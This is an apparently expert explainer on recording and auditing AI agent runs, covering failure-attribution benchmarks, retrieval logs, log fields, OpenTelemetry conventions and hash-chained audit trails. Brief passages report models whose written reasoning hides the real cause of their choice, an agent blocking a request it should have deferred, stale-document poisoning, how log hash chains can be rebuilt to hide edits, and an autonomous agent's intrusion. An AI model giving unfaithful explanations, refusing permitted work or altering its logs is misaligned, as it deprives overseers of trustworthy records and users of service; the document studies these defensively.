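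The same five models also tried to locate the origins of natural failures in 218 of the TraceElephant runs. With the full view, their step accuracy was between 10% and 24%, far below the best scores on the artificial traces. When the researchers blanked out the content, step and component accuracy both fell to zero. Even guessing should sometimes find the right component, so the models were probably declining to answer. Removing content therefore lowered accuracy on natural failures too, but this test removed all of it at once, so it can't show that decisions matter more than, say, tool results. The researchers also cut long requests to 3,000 characters, which may explain why these newer models did worse than GPT-4o had.

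### When the log fits several causes

If two origins would leave the same log, the correct answer is that the log does not identify the cause, which is called abstention. Suppose the shop's log shows that the agent searched the help pages and then cited last year's refund deadline, but not the text of the page it retrieved. The search may have returned an outdated page, or the model may have misread a current one. An auditor who guesses may send an engineer to repair a part that works.

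The twin traces in TelemetrySuffBench can be used to test this, because once they are identical, the evidence doesn't support any single origin. Zhu and Pu told the models to abstain if the evidence did not identify one origin. They also tried telling the models to rule out the alternative origins before answering. The table shows, in percent, how often each model named an origin when it should have abstained, and how often it abstained when the log contained the answer.

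| Model | Unsupported answers, basic instruction | Unsupported answers, ruling out alternatives | Needless abstention, basic instruction | Needless abstention, ruling out alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4 | 13.9 | 24.3 | 34.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 38.9 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

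These figures are for logs that still contained a lot of information. When the researchers removed most of it, no model named an origin. Logs are therefore dangerous when they look complete but lack the field needed to tell the possible origins apart. GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite problem, abstaining on a third of the answerable cases after the stricter instruction.

An auditor that abstains can still list the causes that fit the log and name the record that would have told them apart, which gives the operator a reason to start keeping that record. An operator can also test its own judge before trusting it, by removing a decisive field from a trace with a known cause and checking whether the judge still names a cause.

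### Does a failure have a single cause?

Both accuracy scores are based on the assumption that each failed run has one correct label. Kim and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. They asked three experts to read 289 runs independently and mark every step that contributed to failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of a good strategy. For example, one expert might think the agents should have searched the web first, while another would accept starting with code on the same task.

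The researchers conclude that earlier tests underrated language models by counting reasonable answers as wrong. They ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how often it blamed them, and compared the ranking with the experts'. On the longer runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 for random rankings. This shows that the models find steps that experts also consider faulty, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The ranking score gives partial credit, unlike step accuracy, so the results aren't comparable with the older ones. The experts also had no shared rule for what counts as a cause and could mark any number of steps, both of which lower agreement.

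Shared rules reduce disagreement about where a failure began, but don't eliminate it. In LongRCA Bench, annotators used the same definition and each had to choose a single step, yet pairs of annotators chose the same step only 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, the choices were more than 20 steps apart.

The rules for deciding where a failure began also differ between test sets. Suppose the shop's agent proposes a refund of $620 instead of $62, and the check before payment lets it through. The origin is the proposal under LongRCA Bench's rules, because that step introduced an error that nobody repaired. TraceElephant's rules place the origin at the check, because the run could still have succeeded until the check missed the error. Both labels are useful, and the shop should probably fix both steps. An audit report that names one cause should state which rule it used.

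Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replaced judgement with measurement. They restarted a coding agent many times from different steps of its own failed runs and counted how often it went on to succeed. If V(t) is the chance of success when the agent continues after step t, then

drop at step t = V(t − 1) − V(t)

In a failed run, the drops in the agent's chance of success add up to its usual success rate on the task. Suppose the agent normally succeeds 60% of the time, and its chance falls to 50% at step 4, 10% at step 9 and zero at step 15. These steps account for one sixth, two thirds and one sixth of the loss, so several steps can contribute to the same failure in different amounts.

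The researchers did this for 47 failed runs, averaging 331 restarts per run. They also asked four judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, to mark the first mistake in each run. The judges marked a step in 162 of their 188 answers and found no mistake in the other 26. Of the 162 marked steps, 107 (66%) showed no drop in the chance of success, and only seven matched the largest drop. Two thirds of the marked steps came from runs in which no single drop made up half of the loss, which supports the view that many failures have several causes. The two GPT-6 models also marked a mistake in eight of ten successful runs.

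The judges may still have been right about what to fix, because the measure compares each action with what the same agent usually does. If an agent misreads the refund policy nine times out of ten, its chance of success is already low before it reads the policy. Misreading it then lowers that chance only slightly, even though correcting that step would repair the run. The measured drops are more useful for deciding when to restart a run. Restarting at the point they indicated raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a judge labeled lowered it slightly.

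Few operators could apply this method to every failure. It requires the full message history and an exact copy of the environment at each step, and the researchers reconstructed only 70 of the 94 runs they tried. It also works only on tasks where the agent sometimes succeeds, and only 21 of their 150 tasks met that condition well enough to be useful. A shop would need a copy of its order database and a fake payment service so that replaying a run doesn't issue the same real refund 331 times.

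### How accurate is automated attribution now?

Reported accuracy on Who&When has risen greatly since 2025. For each of three test sets, the table lists the highest step accuracy (%) from late 2026, the same method's component accuracy (%), and the average length of runs in the full set.

| Test set | Average steps | Source | Component accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 22 | Deng and colleagues | 72.3 | 52.7 |
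| Who&When Pro (300 text runs) | 7.5 | Deng and colleagues | 85.4 | 80.3 |
| LongRCA Bench | 156 | Zhang and colleagues | 51.1 | 24.1 |

Deng and colleagues' method maps which earlier results each step used, then traces suspicious results back to their source. It scored 80.3% on Who&When Pro, but that is the least informative of these figures for an operator because researchers planted the errors in those runs, most of which are short. On LongRCA Bench, where the failures arose naturally, the best method identified the labelled step in only a quarter of the runs and came within five steps of it in 37%.

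Better models account for much of the progress. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on the Who&When logs with simple instructions and no special method. GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact step in 52% of the short runs and 36% of the long ones, or about 47% overall when weighted by their share of the full set. That is about the same as the 46.7% that *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reached on the full set with a purpose-built method and a different model.

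Luo and colleagues' method works backwards from the final answer through handoffs, where one agent assigns work to another, and through distinctive values, such as an order number, that recur in several steps. On LongRCA Bench, it found the exact step where the failure began in 21.8% of runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Given the same instructions but the complete text of every step, the model found it in 17.9%. So a judge may do better with a well-chosen part of a long trace than with all of it. The operator still needs to store the whole trace, because nobody knows which part will matter until a run has failed.

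TraceElephant is still hard for a method that does not know the correct answer. Using the small model Qwen3.5-9B, the method of Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues found the exact step where the failure began in 35.7% of Captain-Agent runs and 23.2% of Magentic-One runs, with fewer than 50 runs for each system.

Two trained people choose the same step in only 40% of long runs, so it would be unfair to expect 100% from any of these methods. But a judge that misses the exact step in most long runs can't establish where the failure began. It can suggest where to look first, and an engineer has to open that step and check what the model received, what it decided and what it did with the result.

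## What must be kept about the sources an agent retrieved?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an agent answers from sources it retrieves. Even when its reply cites a single page, the search that led from the user's words to that page can fail at several points. As in Zhu and Pu's traces, finding where a failure began requires knowing what each component selected and where it came from, so the log has to cover every stage of the search.

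### One wrong refusal, four possible causes

In June, a customer of the online shop writes, "got the blender in march its broke again want my money back not another one". According to the order database, the shop replaced the blender in April. One passage of the shop's help page "Faulty items" offers a repair or a replacement for a first fault. Another passage lets the customer choose a refund instead if the fault is a repeat. The agent wrongly refuses the refund, offers a second replacement and cites "Faulty items".

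There are five things to record between her message and the end of that reply:

1. the customer's words, exactly as she typed them
2. the search query that the system wrote from them
3. the candidates, meaning the passages that the search engine returned, with their ranks
4. the passages that the program placed in the model's context, often only the first few candidates
5. the passages that the model cited

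A log that keeps only the citation or the document's name covers only the last of these. "Faulty items" is the right page, so an engineer reading such a log would have no reason to suspect the search. But at least four faults could have led to the same reply and citation.

| Cause | Log line that decides | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| The query left out the repeat fault | Query: "broken blender replacement" | The step that writes queries |
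| The right passage ranked too low | Query: "refund after repeat fault". Repeat-fault passage: rank 7. Passed to the model: ranks 1–5 | The ranking, or the number of passages passed on |
| The passage was out of date | Repeat-fault passage, version of May 2025: "we will send a further replacement" | The search index |
| The model ignored or misread the passage | Context: current repeat-fault passage, "you may choose a refund" | The model or its instructions |

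The engineer should look at the context first. If it contains the current refund rule, the search worked. If not, the candidate list shows whether the search found the rule. A bad query can also push the right passage down to rank 7, so a low rank does not prove that the ranking is faulty. The engineer can check by searching the same index with a better query. If the passage now comes first, the original query caused the low rank.

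That check requires the search settings and the version of the index, which operators can easily fail to keep. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (Bako, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared a new search method with Airbnb's existing search service on 132 real support cases. The agent's quotations were enough to reconstruct the correct procedure in 83.3% of cases with the new method and 59.8% with the old one. The researchers couldn't fully explain the gap, because the new method allowed further searches while the agent was writing and they had no record of how the old service rewrote queries, how it ranked candidates or how fresh its index was.

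### The record that separates each failure from the rest

*Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, by Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024), gives an early list of failures from three projects in research, education and biomedicine. They concluded that engineers can validate such a system only while it is in operation, so its logs are part of the test. The table below gives a different list of seven failures, limited to finding and using a source.

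| Failure | Record that identifies it |
|---|---|
| The answer was not in the collection | A copy or list of the collection on that date, in which thorough searches find no answer |
| The system rewrote the query wrongly | The user's words next to the query, and a corrected query that finds the passage |
| The right passage ranked too low | A sound query, and a candidate list that continues past the passages used |
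| The program cut the passage for length | A high rank in the candidate list, but a context that lacks some or all of the passage |
| The model ignored or misread the passage | The full, current passage in the context, and a reply that contradicts it |
| Sources conflicted | Two passages in the context with different answers, and the date and status of each |
| The source was out of date | The version of the passage and the dates between which it applied |

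It is hard to establish that an answer was missing from the collection, because a search that finds nothing may just be a bad search. Bako and colleagues read the 22 Airbnb cases in which the agent's quotations were insufficient. Typically the agent had fetched relevant articles, but these lacked a step that experienced staff knew and nobody had written down. Better search would not have helped. (This was the researchers' own reading, and they did not count the cases by cause.)

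Agents may fill such a gap with other text they find. In *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), builders such as GPT-6 Astra made support agents from a company's documents. When the researchers deleted the clause that named the team responsible for exporting audit logs, the agents from six of the seven builders failed every ticket on the subject. They sent customers' requests to a team named only in a note that the company had marked as no longer applicable. The log of such a run contains a real source for the wrong answer, so an auditor might not notice that the right source did not exist.

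Source text can be cut at two points. Some search engines index only the beginning of each document, so a search can't match a rule near the end. Later, the program may delete old search results from the model's context to save space. The log therefore needs to include the context at the step where the model decided, because a list of everything the agent retrieved may include results that had already been deleted.

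### Was it the search or the model?

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for separating the two. A context is sufficient if someone could use the information in it to give a plausible, definite answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, applied this definition to 115 difficult examples and agreed with people's labels 93% of the time.

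An operator can apply the label to live traffic because doing so doesn't require knowing the correct answer. But a context can be sufficient and still be wrong. For example, last year's "Faulty items" page gives a definite answer to the blender question, and only the version record shows that the answer no longer applies.

Joren and colleagues found that models often gave wrong answers even when the retrieved text contained enough information to answer. When it didn't, they still answered 35–62% of questions correctly, partly because they had learned the answer in training or guessed right. So a correct answer is weak evidence that the search worked. Models also declined to answer less often when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without it and 52% with it. The models tested are old, so these rates probably don't apply to current ones, but the method still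 does.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for cases where the operator knows what the right answer required. The first check is whether the context contained the necessary evidence. If it did not, the search failed. If the evidence was there but the answer departs from it, the model failed. If neither check finds a problem, the reference answer or the grader may be wrong, and a person should review the case. On 600 simulated wrong answers with known causes, the rule attributed 306 to the search and 260 to the model, left 34 undecided, and matched the planted cause 91% of the time. Real failures are likely to be less clear-cut. When evidence is missing, the rule also attributes the failure only to the search, but the model should then have reported that it could not find the answer, so both may need repair.

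*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) measured the two kinds of fault with simulated bank customers and a collection of 698 documents. The best agent completed 25.5% of tasks when it had to search. When the researchers supplied every document a task required, the best score was 39.7%. So search caused many failures, but agents failed most tasks even without having to search. When the researchers put the whole collection in the context, the best score was only about 12%. A log showing that the right passage was somewhere in a long context therefore doesn't establish that the model could find and apply it. The log should also show what surrounded the passage.

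How many of the necessary documents are found depends on the agent as well as the search engine. With the same engine, Claude Opus 4.5 found 57% of them and GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning found 28%. The agents write their own queries, so an engineer who sees only the retrieved documents might blame the search engine for an agent's poor queries.

A model can also read all the evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes a request to backdate a subscription refund without proof of cancellation. The agent made both required checks, which showed that no cancellation record existed and that the conditions for a refund were incomplete. It then blocked the request when it should have deferred it.

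### How typos and vague wording affect the search

Typos had little effect on agents in AgentPerturb, but a search engine can be more sensitive to them than a language model. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that determine when to search. On questions that require several facts, spelling errors lowered the accuracy of one model, QwQ-32B, from 63.4% to 50.6%. The errors were severe (one question began "Who is ght childer ar the directer"), so ordinary typos would probably lower accuracy less.

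People's own rewordings also did harm. One question was which of two films, one of them *Harvest: 3,000 Years*, had the director who was born earlier. After a person reworded it, the agent's first two searches were almost the same as before. The third was vaguer and the fourth was for a "korean movie director", although Korea wasn't in the question, and both missed the evidence. A log with only the first query would make this run look sound, so the operator should keep every query with its own results. Rewording also changed whether the model searched at all in up to 55% of cases, so the log needs to record decisions not to search.

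Long-winded requests mainly hurt search engines that match words. Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, asked questions about an email archive and padded some of them with chatter. With a word-matching engine, padding lowered the rate at which the right email appeared in the first five results by 28 points, and accuracy fell by 26. With an engine that had learned which terms matter, padding hardly affected the search, and accuracy fell by only 3 points. Indirect requests, which imply a need instead of stating it, lowered accuracy by about 3 points with the second engine but lowered the rate of finding the email by less than 2, so some of the accuracy loss must have arisen after the search.

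Casual wording made no significant difference to Chen and colleagues' results. In *Out of Style* (2025), informal rewrites lowered nine models' answer scores by 8–33%, depending on the model and the set of questions. That study used an older search engine and older models, which may explain the disagreement. *PersonalQuery-Benchmark* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also found that the search engine with the best overall results is not always the best at handling users' writing habits, such as typing "lacseto-free" for "lactose-free". An operator therefore has to test its own engine with its own users' messages.

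Many systems address this problem by having a language model rewrite the query, but rewriting can introduce new errors. In *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, Kotte (2026) found that rewriting lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by 9% on 648 questions about personal finance. In one case, the model changed "transfer stock into my Roth IRA" to "rollover stock into my Roth IRA". The relevant document, which used only the word "transfer", fell from first place to outside the top ten. In another case, the model added "in e-commerce platforms" to a question about taking over someone's payments. Rewriting helped on a small set of questions about COVID-19, where it replaced names such as "2019-nCOV" with the name most documents used.

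Keeping the user's words can also improve the search. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), an entry in a competition on multi-turn question answering, searched with the user's last message joined to the rewrite, which worked better than either one alone. In the blender case, the joined query would still contain "again" and "money back" even if the rewrite had dropped them.

### Old versions and conflicting sources

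A search engine can't easily distinguish an old policy from its replacement. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a time limit that changes from 30 to 60 days. The two versions have almost the same wording, so a customer's question matches both about equally well. If the old version is still in the index, it may rank first.

Models tend to follow what they retrieve. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance in medicine, law, software or platform policy had changed. It then gave models an outdated document on questions they had answered correctly without help. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. A shop's agent is probably even more likely to follow an outdated refund page, because it has no earlier knowledge of the shop's rules that could conflict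 with the page.

Showing the model a date helped only a little. In a further test on 50 of these changes, the researchers gave models an old document and varied the date of the question. Models adjusted their answers much more reliably when the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying. With that end date, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in at least 47, while smaller models improved less. A publication date alone doesn't show whether a rule is still in force, so the operator should store the dates between which each version applied and record whether the model saw them.

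Old documents did far less harm in *Context2Agent Bench*, where adding clearly dated drafts that contradicted the current rules did not reduce the agents' accuracy. The builders read every file in a small collection, so they could compare the versions and discard the drafts. An agent that receives five passages from a large index may get the old version without the new one. *ContextNest* (2026) tests for this in a way an operator could copy. The test adds an outdated version of each of six documents to the index, with five facts changed in each, and includes one question about each changed fact.

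Some conflicts can't be resolved from the documents alone. In one task in *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a retailer's records give conflicting rules for where refunds should go, and only the simulated client knows which is current. If the log contains both passages, an auditor can see that the agent had to ask someone, and that choosing either rule without asking would have been a guess.

### Why live web pages need a stored copy

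The shop controls its own help pages and can keep their history, but a manufacturer's warranty page may change or disappear before anyone investigates the reply. Logging only the page's web address therefore does not preserve what the agent found there.

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which evaluates financial reports written by AI, describes a report that cited a web address for a true claim about a company takeover. The researchers could not find the page, even in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, and concluded that it had never existed. This is plausible, since *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3–13% of the web addresses such systems cite are invented. But the archive doesn't hold every page. A record of the agent's own attempt to fetch the page would have shown whether it existed.

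That record should include failed attempts. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) describes fetches that failed because of slow networks or request limits. If the log contains only a page's address, an auditor can't tell whether the agent read the page or the page never loaded.

For a successful fetch, the operator can store the time with either the text or a content hash, which is a short code computed from the text. In practice, any change to the text changes the hash. If somebody later produces a copy of the warranty page, the operator can use the hash to check whether it matches what the agent received, but nobody can recover the text from the hash. A hash is therefore enough for the shop's own pages if their full history survives elsewhere, while an outside page needs a stored copy wherever storage rules allow one. Either way, the operator should save or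 hash the text that the model received rather than the whole page, because the page may contain advertisements or a clock that change at every visit, and the program may have passed on only part of it.

### A citation does not prove that the model used the source

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between correct and faithful citations. A citation is correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful only if the source was also retrieved and influenced the statement. For example, a model can answer from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite any passage that supports this. The citation is correct but not faithful, because the model would have given the same answer without the passage.

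*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) tested how easily a model can be made to cite a different source. The model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then copied four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a passage about a Batman cartoon and asked the question again. The answer stayed the same, but the model now cited the cartoon passage. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, this happened for 9–15% of the statements tested.

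Khan and Bhuyan's experiment shows that a model can choose a citation by matching words. It doesn't quite support their conclusion that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on such questions, because it measures how often a planted phrase can attract a citation, and in normal use nobody plants one. The four planted words also give the cartoon passage a little real support for the answer. The model had only 7 billion parameters. Wallat and colleagues had reported a rate of up to 57% for a much larger model, but they counted differently, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for current agents.

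Checking quotations against their sources rules out invented quotations, but it doesn't show whether a genuine quotation influenced the advice beside it. At Airbnb, a program rejected any quotation that did not appear in the cited article, and all 1,769 quotations in the final output passed.

If the log contains the full context, the operator can test whether a cited passage influenced the reply by rerunning the step several times with and without it. If the blender reply changes when the first-fault passage is missing, the passage probably influenced it. If the reply doesn't change, the model may not have used the passage, or another passage may have contained the same rule.

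## What should a log entry contain, and what limits apply?

The search record covers only one part of a run. To investigate a failure of the shop's agent, an auditor also needs the customer's words, the agent's actions and their effects outside the agent. These details also put customers' names, addresses and complaints in the log, so an operator has to decide who may read it and how long to keep it, as well as which fields to record.

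### The fields of a complete entry

The table lists the fields of a complete entry for one request. Some fields, such as the context, have a new value at each step, while others, such as the raw request, have only one.

| Field | What an auditor can find out from it |
|---|---|
| Raw request and time | What did the customer write, before any software changed it? |
| Context as sent, at each step | What text did the model have when it chose its next action? |
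| Versions of the model, instructions, tools and agent program | Is this the agent that the operator tested and approved? |
| Settings | Was the output unusually random, or did a length limit cut it off? |
| Search queries, candidates and passages used | Did the search find the right source, in the right version? |
| Tool arguments and results | What did the agent ask each tool to do, and what came back? |
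| Approvals | Which person or rule allowed the action, and on what information? |
| Reply | What did the agent tell the customer? |
| Resulting change of state | Did the order database or the payment provider record what the reply claims? |
| User's reaction | Did the customer accept the result, correct it, ask again or give up? |
| Identifiers | Which steps, messages and outside transactions belong together? |

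The version field should include both the model the program requested and the model that answered. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists a separate field for each, with "gpt-4" as an example of a requested model and "gpt-4-0613" as an example of a responding one. A general name can later refer to a newer version, so an operator who logs only that name may not notice that the model changed. *Gen AI* also lists a field for why the model stopped writing, which lets an engineer tell a truncated reply from a bad one.

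Shared identifiers link records from different systems. If the shop sends the tool call's identifier to its payment provider with each refund, an auditor can later match the provider's record to the step that caused it. Otherwise she has to match times and amounts, which is unreliable if two customers each get $62 back in the same minute.

The user's reaction can come long after the run ends. A customer may phone a week later, or an employee may quietly undo the agent's action. Somebody has to link these events to the original run, or the log will show that run as a success.

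### A sample record

The table shows a short record of the case in which the agent cancels the wrong one of a customer's two orders.

| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Run 90412, conversation 3387, customer K71 |
| Raw request | 09:14:02, "cancel my order pls" |
| Versions | Agent 3.2, model version of 6 October, instructions 17, tool list 9 |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, output limit 2,000 tokens |
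| Context as sent | Stored copies C1, C2 and C3, one for each model call |
| Search | None |
| Step 1, tool call | list_orders, customer K71 |
| Step 1, result | 4471, desk lamp, not shipped; 4478, kettle, not shipped |
| Step 2, written reasoning | "The customer wants to cancel the lamp." |
| Step 2, tool call | cancel_order, order 4471 |
| Step 2, approval | Automatic, under rule 4 (unshipped orders below $100) |
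| Step 2, result | "4471 cancelled" |
| Change of state | Order database, 09:14:09: order 4471 changed from "open" to "cancelled" |
| Step 3, reply | 09:14:11, "I have cancelled your desk lamp." |
| User's reaction | 09:16:30, "no the kettle!!" |

An engineer can see that the agent had both orders before it cancelled one, that it asked no question, and that the tool did what the agent requested. She then opens context C2 to check whether anything in it indicated that the customer meant the lamp. If nothing did, the failure began with the choice at step 2. She may also want to change rule 4, which checks the price and shipping status but not whether the customer identified the order.

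### Who approved the version that failed?

"Instructions 17" in the sample record is useful only if another record holds the text of those instructions and the name of whoever approved them. In January 2026, Ojewale and colleagues proposed an audit trail designed mainly for this second kind of record.

In their design, every event has the same core fields: an identifier, a time, the system and person or program responsible, the type of event, and the model, dataset and deployment it concerns. It also has room for details and for the hashes that reveal tampering. Software writes most events, such as the end of a test or a change to the instructions. People write three types:

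- an approval, for example of a new version
- a waiver, which allows an exception to a normal rule for a limited time or purpose
- an attestation, which is a signed-off statement, for example that testing is complete

For each of these, the person gives a reason, the versions covered, any conditions, and links to supporting documents such as a risk assessment. An auditor can then filter the events for one deployment and check, for example, whether version 17 of the instructions went live before or after approval. An industry could also add its own rules to the format, such as requiring approval for every release.

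This trail contains little about what happened in a conversation. For each request, it can store hashes of the request and the reply, and a pointer to a fuller log with stricter access. The engineer investigating the cancelled lamp would need that fuller log. Ojewale and colleagues built a small Python library to show that developers can add such a trail with little code, but they left testing whether it helps auditors reach better conclusions to future research.

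Several organisations are responsible for recording. The agent's developers have to write software that captures each tool call and its result. The shop using the agent then has to turn on the capture, protect the log and monitor it for problems. When several agents share a task, whoever runs the coordinating program has to pass the identifiers from one agent to the next, or the trace will break at every handoff.

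### What the common formats record by default

Operators don't have to invent their own log format, because OpenTelemetry and OpenInference both have conventions for AI applications. Both conventions can record much more than they do by default.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* divides fields into those that software should record by default and those it should record only if the operator opts in. The table shows the main fields as of April 2026.

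| Part of the trace | By default | Only if the operator opts in |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Model name, token counts, errors | Instructions, messages sent to the model, its output |
| Search | Identifier of the data source, errors | Search query, documents found |
| Tool call | Tool name and description, errors | Arguments, result |

With the default settings, the record of the cancelled lamp would show successful calls to "list_orders" and "cancel_order" but neither order number. This record resembles the reduced traces in Zhu and Pu's experiment. Models given those traces detected nearly every failure but almost never found its origin. An operator who assumes that a standard installation records everything may not notice the missing data until a customer complains.

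OpenTelemetry leaves the content out because it is often large and sensitive, and because an operator may want to control access to customers' messages separately from access to technical data. For production systems that handle sensitive data, it recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference to it in the trace. But the April text had no agreed method for recording those references, only a note to write one, so one company's tool may be unable to follow references created by another company's software.

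OpenInference has the opposite default. Its settings for hiding inputs, outputs, images and other content are all off until the operator changes them, so an operator who installs it without reading the documentation will store customers' messages in full. When an operator does hide something, the software replaces it with a fixed placeholder, so an auditor can tell hidden text from text that was missing or empty. This helps the auditor decide when to abstain, because they know that the evidence existed and that the operator removed it.

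The formats also differ in what they record about retrieved documents. In OpenTelemetry, the record of each document should contain at least an identifier and a relevance score. OpenInference's *Semantic Conventions* also has fields for the document's text and for metadata, such as its date. If the shop edits its "Faulty items" page, an engineer can't recover the old wording from the identifier alone. If the operator had opted in to recording the full context, she could still find any passage that was passed to the model, but not one that ranked too low to be included.

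When OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI fields to a separate repository in June 2026, none were designed for approvals, changes of state in outside systems, or the user's reaction. An operator can add its own fields for these, but other companies' tools may not support them. The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that as of 21 August they were still labelled as in development and had no official release. Wang's employer, TrueFoundry, sells software that exports data in this format, so it has little reason to exaggerate the format's immaturity. An operator should therefore record which version of the conventions each trace follows. Otherwise, if a field is renamed, a search for its new name may miss older traces.

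Software that runs agents also has to support the format before anyone can use it. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), adding support to each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time because developers have to find the right places in its code, test the output and keep up with later changes. The project is testing whether AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the result. Some providers now do part of the work themselves. Smith reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026) that Anthropic began a public beta in October that exports traces from its platform in OpenTelemetry's format.

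### The model's own account of its reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an operator can log whatever part of it the provider returns. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, a guide for Amazon's cloud customers, lists "decision rationale" among the standard fields of a log.

Written reasoning can save an engineer time because it may contain an assumption that appears nowhere else, or a plan that the agent considered and dropped. In HiL-Bench, for example, researchers had to read the reasoning to learn that Claude had sometimes recognised it was stuck.

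The reasoning a model generates may be plausible without being what produced the action. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then often chose A on a new question where it was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Those models are old, so the study doesn't show how often current models do this, but it is enough to show that an auditor can't establish the cause of an action just by reading the model's explanation.

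The log may not contain the model's full reasoning, since some providers, such as OpenAI with Codex, return only a summary in readable form. An auditor should know whether the reasoning field contains the original reasoning, a summary of it, or an explanation the agent wrote afterwards at the operator's request.

Statements about events in an agent's reasoning are easy to check against the trace. For example, if the agent wrote "I looked up both orders", the trace should contain both lookups. Checking a statement about causes requires an experiment like the one for citations. If the agent wrote that it chose the lamp because the customer had asked about lamps on Monday, an engineer can rerun the step with and without Monday's message and compare the choices.

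The rest of the log has a milder form of the same problem. Ojewale and colleagues point out that an audit trail can establish the order of events but not that one event caused another. The agent cancelled the lamp, which was first on the list of orders. That is a good reason to rerun the step with the list reversed, but it doesn't prove that the agent simply takes the first item.

### How hash chaining reveals tampering

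An auditor from outside the shop has a reason to doubt the shop's own records. If the agent refunded the wrong customer, somebody could edit the log before the auditor arrives. Hash chaining makes such edits detectable. It uses the same kind of short code that can identify a stored web page, but links each code to the one before it:

hash of entry n = H(text of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Here H is a standard function such as SHA-256. In the library that Ojewale and colleagues built, the program does the following:

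1. It writes the entry in a fixed format, so that the same content always produces the same text.
2. It adds the hash of the previous entry. The first entry has no predecessor, so the program uses the word "GENESIS".
3. It computes a hash of the whole and stores it with the entry.
4. It uses that hash when it writes the next entry.

To verify the log, an auditor's program recalculates the hashes from the beginning and reports the first entry that doesn't match. If somebody changes "cancel_order 4471" to "cancel_order 4478" in entry 500, that entry's stored hash no longer matches its text. If they replace the hash too, entry 501 no longer matches, because its hash depends on the old value.

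However, the person can recalculate every hash from entry 500 onwards, because the method is public and a computer can do it in moments. The false log then passes the check. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026), an article on a logging package by Brian Kuan, describes the same problem. An operator can delete a whole day's records and rebuild the chain, and the file will still be consistent.

A witness outside the operator's control can prevent this by periodically storing the number of entries and the latest hash. If the witness has a hash for entry 5,000 and the log now has a different one there, somebody changed the log. If the shop runs the witness itself, the check may reassure the shop, but outsiders have no reason to trust the result. Even with a good witness, the operator can alter new entries until the next hash is stored, which could be up to an hour if the witness stores one hourly.

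Replaying a hash chain cannot rule out tampering unless there is an outside record to check it against. If somebody removes the last 20 entries, all the remaining hashes still match. Ojewale and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log. For stricter uses they suggest digital signatures, which stop an intruder who lacks the signing key but not an operator who holds it.

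A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the software never logged. If the refund tool bypasses the logging program, the chain will be intact but the refund will be missing from it. The chain also cannot show that a logged statement is false. To find missing or false entries, an auditor needs records kept by another party. For example, she can compare the payment provider's list of refunds with the refunds in the log and investigate any that appear in only one.

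Storage that forbids changes also protects old entries. AWS recommends it for records an organisation needs for compliance, and its strictest setting stops anyone from deleting a file before a set date. Neither this storage nor a witness can help with entries the software failed to write.

Incomplete logs also cause problems in practice. Kuan told Zorz about a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an autonomous agent took about 17,600 actions over five days. Investigators could retrieve only some of its logs. Even a complete log of that length would need software to search it, because reading one action a minute without a break would take more than 12 days.

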